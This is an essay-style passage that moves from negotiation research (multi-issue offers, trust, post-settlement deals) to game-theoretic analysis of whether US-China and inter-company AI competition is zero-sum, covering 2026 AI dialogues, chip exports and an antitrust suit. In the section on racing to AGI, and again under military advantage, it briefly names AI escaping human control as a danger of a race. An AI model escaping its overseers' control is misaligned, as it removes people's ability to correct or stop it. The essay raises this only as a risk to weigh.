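Yao and colleagues first combined the results of 25 papers, covering 1,728 pairs of negotiators. Pairs who made more multi-issue offers tended to reach higher joint gains, with a correlation of 0.31 on a scale from −1 to 1. Pairs who made more single-issue offers tended to reach lower joint gains, with a correlation of −0.23. The link with multi-issue offers held after the researchers controlled for how much information the negotiators shared directly, but it was weak and statistically unreliable among MBA students,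 for reasons that remain unclear.

They then studied 96 Chinese senior managers negotiating the sale of a television cartoon. Managers who reported less trust in other people made more multi-issue offers. The best-performing pairs usually offered packages with no useful trade first, mostly in the first half of the talks, and useful trades in the final quarter. A rejected first package is therefore no reason to go back to discussing one issue at a time.

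In a final experiment, 138 Chinese students negotiated online in pairs. The researchers told some that their partner had answered an earlier questionnaire honestly, and others that their partner had exaggerated or concealed some facts to look good. The less trusting pairs made more multi-issue offers and achieved almost exactly the same joint gains as the trusting pairs. Multi-issue offers were associated with higher joint gains in both groups, but information sharing was associated with them only among the trusting pairs.

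The researchers assigned trust at random but let the students choose their offers, so better negotiators may have made more package offers. Older experiments that Yao and colleagues review help answer this objection, because they required some people to negotiate one issue at a time and others to offer only packages. The second group did better. In both of the newer studies, however, package offers improved understanding of the other side only among people who, in a picture-matching task, judged things by their overall resemblance rather than by a single feature. Others may need to write the offers down side by side and compare them.

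### When negotiators aren't trying to find out

Negotiators need to think about the information they receive, and expecting to explain how they negotiated can prompt them to do so. In De Dreu, Koole and Steinel's *Unfixing the Fixed Pie* (2000), negotiators who were told they would have to account for the way they negotiated gave up the fixed-pie assumption more often and reached better joint agreements. In a second experiment, everyone received the same information about the other side, and accountable negotiators still revised their beliefs more. The amount of information could not explain this difference, which bears on the dispute over whether negotiators lack information or misread it. A manager can apply the finding by telling a negotiator before the talks that they will have to explain afterwards how they learned what the other side wanted.

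Wanting the other side to do well can also help, provided you don't give way too easily. De Dreu, Weingart and Kwon (2000), in *Influence of social motives on integrative negotiations*, combined earlier studies and found that negotiators who cared about both sides' results solved more problems and reached higher joint gains than selfish ones, except when they had little resistance to yielding. Two generous people who yield easily may settle for 44–44 and leave satisfied. It is better to hold firm on the total you need while staying flexible about which issues supply it.

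Selfish negotiators can also find trades if they think about what the other side wants. In an experiment with 88 pairs, selfish pairs who considered only their own perspectives earned about 251 points together. Selfish pairs who took the other side's perspective earned about 296, almost the same as pairs who cared about both sides' results from the start. The selfish perspective-takers achieved this by logrolling more as the rounds went on. Perspective-taking did not help when the issues were purely distributive, because there was no trade to discover.

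### After a deal

Negotiators can look for a better deal even after they have signed one. Howard Raiffa proposed a "post-settlement settlement," which Bazerman describes as a last, low-risk chance to find trades. The two sides hire a third party to search for an improvement, and each can veto it and return to the original agreement. If the buyer and seller had signed a deal worth 44 to each, both would accept one worth 62 to each. The seller would veto a deal worth 80 to the buyer if it reduced the seller's own share to 32.

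The veto makes revealing priorities much less risky, because the first deal sets a minimum for each side. Both sides may still be tempted to exaggerate, since the third party can only work with what they report. A seller who overstates the cost of fast delivery may get a larger share of the improvement or prevent the third party from finding it. Bazerman also suggests a simpler version, in which the parties agree to review the contract after about three months.

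Reopening a deal is riskier when something has gone wrong. Hemsley (2024), in *Opening the Negotiation System*, studied partners who had to renegotiate because of problems in carrying out their agreement. For them, integrative strategies could produce worse joint results than distributive ones. This is a single dissertation, but most other research could not have detected the problem. Hemsley cites a review in which 90% of negotiation studies dealt with the bargaining itself rather than planning or what happened after the agreement.

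In the contract example, a good trade could still turn out badly for the buyer. If the buyer agrees to pay early in return for fast delivery and the seller then delivers slowly, the buyer's 62 points fall to 22. Under the compromise on every issue, the same slow delivery would have reduced the buyer's points from 44 to 24. The buyer has also already paid, so has less to bargain with in the second round of talks. Holding back part of the payment until the goods arrive would keep most of the trade and reduce that risk.

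## How to judge whether AI competition is zero-sum

In bargaining exercises, psychologists can check people's beliefs against known payoffs. Nobody can do this for AI competition between the United States and China, or between the companies that build AI, because the payoffs are unknown. It can still help to ask how much one side loses when its rival gains, and whether a race leaves both sides worse off than holding back would.

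### How much a rival's gain hurts

In 1988 the political scientist Joseph Grieco expressed the concern about relative gains as a formula:

U = V − k(W − V)

Here V is what a state gains from a deal, W is what its rival gains, and k is how much the state minds falling behind. U is what the deal is worth to the state once it takes the rival's gain into account.

Suppose a deal gives A 6 and B 9, while no deal gives both nothing, and A values the deal at its own gain minus k times B's lead. If k is 1, the deal is worth 6 − 3 = 3 to A, who accepts. If k is 3, it is worth 6 − 9 = −3, and A refuses even though the deal would have left it better off in absolute terms. If B hands 1.5 to A, each gets 7.5, and with no gap between them the deal is worth 7.5 to each at any k. Even a transfer of 0.5 would get A to accept at k = 3. This works only if B can hand over part of its gain, which is easy with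 money or tariff cuts but not with a lead in cyberweapons.

Two states that care only about the difference between their gains can't both benefit from a deal, just as a buyer and seller can't if they care only about being ahead. If the states gain V and W, their payoffs are V − W and W − V, which always add up to zero. Grieco's formula approaches this case as k, the weight a state puts on the difference, grows without limit. Someone who opposes a deal because "it helps China" has mentioned only W, China's gain, and still has to say what V and k are.

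Grieco thought that k was always above zero and rose as relations worsened. In 1991, Duncan Snidal and Robert Powell each replied with an account of when it should be high. Snidal argued that relative gains matter most when there are only two states. When there are many, a state that refuses good deals with a rival falls behind the others that accept them. Powell argued that a rival's larger gain matters when the rival could later use it to attack with acceptable losses. If war would ruin the winner too, a state can safely let its rival gain more. Snidal's argument gives little reason to worry less about relative gains in an AI contest with two clear leaders. Whether Powell's does depends on whether AI will let states attack without heavy losses.

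### Whether a race makes both sides worse off

Suppose that each side can either race or hold back. In a zero-sum contest, the two payoffs add up to the same total whatever the sides do. If the contest is also symmetric, each side gets half the total whether both race or both hold back. If one side starts ahead, the shares may be unequal, but whatever one side loses when both race instead of holding back, the other gains. So if a mutual race would leave both sides worse off than mutual restraint, the contest isn't zero-sum.

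Such a race may be a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side ranks the outcomes from best to worst as follows: racing alone, both holding back, both racing, and holding back alone. Each side does better by racing whatever the other does, yet if both race, both end up worse off than if they had held back. The race may instead be a stag hunt, in which both holding back is the best outcome for each side, followed by racing alone, both racing, and holding back alone. Each side then does best by matching the other. The name comes from a story by Rousseau about hunters who can catch a stag only together, though each could catch something smaller alone.

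*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) applies these games to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as the most competent humans at every cognitive task. It starts with the payoffs that supporters of racing seem to assume, then revises them three times.

| Step in the argument | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
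| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Add the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Doubt that the winner can dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Add the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The dangers in the second row include AI that escapes human control, misuse by whoever controls it, and a preventive war by the side that is losing. A race also leaves less time for safety research. If it doubled the speed of development, researchers would have half as long to study each generation of systems before the next. The third row reflects the possibility that rivals steal the leader's models or sabotage its data centres. The fourth adds what the two sides could gain from shared safety research and agreed limits.

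The first two rows are prisoner's dilemmas and the last is a stag hunt. Even the first is not zero-sum, because the two sides get 6 points in total if both hold back and 4 if both race. But the dangers alone do not make restraint the better choice. In the third row, racing is never worse than holding back, and it is better if the rival races. A government could accept everything Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write about the dangers, doubt that cooperation would add much, and still decide to race.

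With the payoffs in the last row, holding back is the better choice if there is more than a one-in-three chance that the rival also holds back. That threshold is only an illustration, since Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum ask readers to rely on the order of the payoffs, not their size. They also mention that human extinction might be worse than a rival's victory. If a mutual race were worse than holding back while the rival races, and the rest of the last row stayed the same, holding back would be the better choice whatever the rival did.

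Governments in a stag hunt that mistake it for a prisoner's dilemma will race needlessly. Correcting the mistake may be enough to prevent the race, if each side also learns that the other has corrected it. In a real prisoner's dilemma, accurate beliefs don't solve the problem, because each side correctly sees that the other would gain by racing alone. The two sides need verification, so that each can see whether the other is keeping its promise, and enforcement, so that cheating leaves the cheater worse off. In the first row, a penalty of more than 1 point for racing alone would turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt.

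Neither is easy to arrange. Inspectors can find large data centres, but they can't easily detect a better algorithm, and their visits may expose secrets unrelated to the agreement. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention severe economic sanctions as a starting point for enforcement, but acknowledge that few concrete proposals are strong enough to restrain a major power.

### Is China racing?

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In both of the games above, the usual reason for racing is fear that the other side will. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke argued in The Wire China in 2025 that China was not racing to AGI. They wrote that most of its influential policy advisers doubted AGI was imminent, and that the government was promoting the use of AI throughout the economy,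 with no sign of a crash programme like the Manhattan Project.

Rendall and colleagues similarly wrote in October 2026 that China did not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people. Chinese companies may have different aims from their government. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) cites a report that Alibaba's chief executive called AGI the company's primary objective. The government's plans could also change, particularly if it sees the United States racing, so Washington's fear of a race could lead it to start one.

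### Accidents and military command

The two countries' interests are most closely aligned on preventing accidents. In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao warns that one country may mistake the other's malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack, and that fast systems leave little time to check. Both countries would lose from such a war, and a warning that prevented it would give neither an advantage. Avoiding the war is therefore close to a compatible issue, and a large k is no reason to refuse to cooperate on it.

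The two governments acted on this interest in 2026. They held their first AI dialogue during trade talks in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington later that month, they agreed to continue the dialogue in November and set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents, as Xinhua's *Urgent: China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reports. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, though ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) notes that the summit produced no major breakthroughs.

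After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). His wording, quoted in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026), rules out autonomous AI only for "major military actions", which leaves room for dispute about what counts as major. Xi and President Biden had already agreed in late 2024 that only a human could launch a nuclear strike.

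Both agreements lack detail. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel. In mid-November, public statements still did not specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (2026). These details may be harder to agree on than the principle, because a country that reports an accident reveals a weakness in its own systems. Each country would therefore prefer to receive more information than it shares.

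### Chips and market share

Market share is zero-sum, because a percentage point gained by American companies is a point lost by someone else. *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* (Werbach, 2025) quotes White House adviser Sriram Krishnan, who wants American models on American hardware to do as much of the world's AI processing as possible. But revenue isn't zero-sum in the same way, because a country can lose share of a growing market and still earn more. Half of a $200 billion market is worth more than 70% of a $100 billion market.

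Selling chips is harder to judge. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could export its H200 processors to China, subject to a 25% fee, and critics including Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of selling out national security. Babic and Wong (2026) reply in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race* that the critics overlook what Americans gain from trade with China, such as cheaper electronics and the leverage the US has when other countries depend on its technology. In Grieco's terms, Babic and Wong emphasize America's own gain (V), while the critics focus on China's gain (W) and assume a high sensitivity to gaps between the two (k).

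If Nvidia passes the fee on to its Chinese customers, the fee works like the transfer from B to A in Grieco's example. It can compensate Americans for a commercial gain on the Chinese side, but not for any military gain the chips produce.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, supports export controls for that kind of reason. Amadori and colleagues quote his argument that a country could turn a "temporary lead" into a "durable advantage". If he is right, a chip sold today could affect the balance of power for decades, and k should be high. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it has a commercial interest in the controls, but that doesn't make the argument wrong.

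Babic and Wong think "race" is the wrong word because one country's use of an AI model doesn't use it up. For example, anyone can download and run the models of the Chinese company DeepSeek. Babic and Wong conclude that the competition is more like a stag hunt, a game in which both players do best if they cooperate. Their premise is true of most software, but it doesn't establish what each country gains or loses. Two countries can both use the same design for a cyberweapon, and each may still be worse off because the other has it.

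### Military advantage

The strongest case for calling the contest zero-sum concerns military power, since two countries can't both be ahead. Amadori and colleagues describe a "dominance doctrine", the view that the first country to build sufficiently advanced AI will gain overwhelming power over all others. On this view, once AI systems do most AI research, a small lead would grow by itself. The leader could then develop weapons that disable its rivals' defences, perhaps including their nuclear forces, while suffering little harm itself. By Powell's reasoning, a country that believes this should care a lot about relative gains.

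Critics doubt that a small lead would be enough. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that the leader might have to be many levels of capability ahead, which is difficult if rivals can copy or steal its models. Abiri (2025) points out in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. This is good evidence that leads have been short, but weaker evidence that they will stay short. If AI systems took over AI research, a country with better systems could progress faster, and its lead might grow.

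Even a decisive lead would not make the two countries' interests completely opposed. Rendall and colleagues argue that fear of falling behind could make a country quick to attack in a crisis, and that both countries could lose control of the systems they were rushing to build. Each country would rather be behind and at peace than face some of these outcomes. Floyd Spence left this comparison out of his argument about the SALT treaty.

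The United States and China share an interest in avoiding disaster, but Werbach doubts that either would give up AI tools for finding unknown software flaws, recruiting spies or disrupting enemy systems. A broad ban on military AI would therefore create a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country has reason to cheat whatever the other does. A narrow rule against automating nuclear launch might need much less policing, because neither side wants to automate it.

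### Mistrust and bargaining across issues

People also mistrust proposals for cooperation because of who makes them. In July 2026, Asia Times reported that Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington had asked for AI talks because it feared that China was gaining the upper hand. They expected the United States to tighten its controls on Chinese AI anyway. Their suspicion looks like reactive devaluation, but it may also be a reasonable inference from years of export controls.

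In September Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the US lead, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But a rule that slowed the US and China equally would roughly preserve that lead. His objection is stronger against rules that bind only American companies, or that China could break without being caught.

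Holding AI talks alongside trade talks gives the two governments more to exchange. The United States wants reliable supplies of rare earths, and the two sides are discussing access to China's market for American companies and more predictable treatment for Chinese ones. If they weigh these issues differently, both could gain from logrolling, with each conceding on the issues it cares less about. But one government might treat the accident channel as a concession and hold it back to win something else, and the two could run out of time, as the negotiators who hid a shared preference did.

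### Competition among the companies

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke think the real race to AGI is between American companies, which use the prospect of Chinese AGI to justify it. These companies have reason to fear racing, but they also have reason to continue, because a company that slows down alone may lose customers, staff and investors and would still face the dangers from its rivals' models.

Restraint also becomes harder as the number of companies grows. Suppose four companies face the stag-hunt payoffs in the last row of the table, and a single racer is enough to remove the benefits of holding back. Each company should then hold back only if there is more than a one-in-three chance that all three others will too. If their decisions are independent, each rival must be at least 69% likely to hold back, compared with 33% when there is only one rival. Public statements in favour of slowing down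 may raise these odds a little, but they don't let competitors check on each other or penalise cheating.

An agreement that solved this problem might raise antitrust concerns. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies' leaders had made an unlawful deal among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development (*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, Associated Press, 2026). Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that safety work need not wait for one.

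The contract table in the first section had columns only for the buyer and the seller, but a deal can also affect other people. Companies that agree to release products more slowly may all gain while their customers pay more for less. The public may also gain if the agreement prevents a disaster. A deal that is good for every company involved could therefore be good or bad overall, so antitrust authorities have to consider its effects on everyone else. They have less reason to worry about an agreement to share safety tests than about one that sets prices or release dates.

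Companies would also have to decide what to measure. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms had contributed most to the recent growth in models' capabilities. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and outsiders had typically overestimated the number. A limit on computing power alone would therefore miss much of the progress, though Kaplan still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

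### Whether people who talk of a race believe it is zero-sum

Calling AI competition zero-sum is poor evidence of the fixed-pie bias, because people can benefit from saying it without believing it. Abiri argues that the story of a race for dominance persists partly because it suits companies that want less oversight and politicians who want a simple message. Evidence that the competition isn't zero-sum would not change the behaviour of people who never believed it was.

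Researchers could distinguish what officials believe from what they say publicly by adapting the payoff forms used in bargaining experiments. They could ask American and Chinese officials, in confidence, to rank four outcomes by how good each would be for their own country, and then for the other country: both race, both hold back, only the United States races, and only China races.

The answers about the two shared outcomes would be the most useful. In both a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt, each country prefers mutual restraint to a mutual race. An American official who shares that preference but holds the fixed-pie assumption would conclude that China must prefer the race. The researchers could compare this conclusion with Chinese officials' own answers. Company executives could fill in the same form about their competitors.
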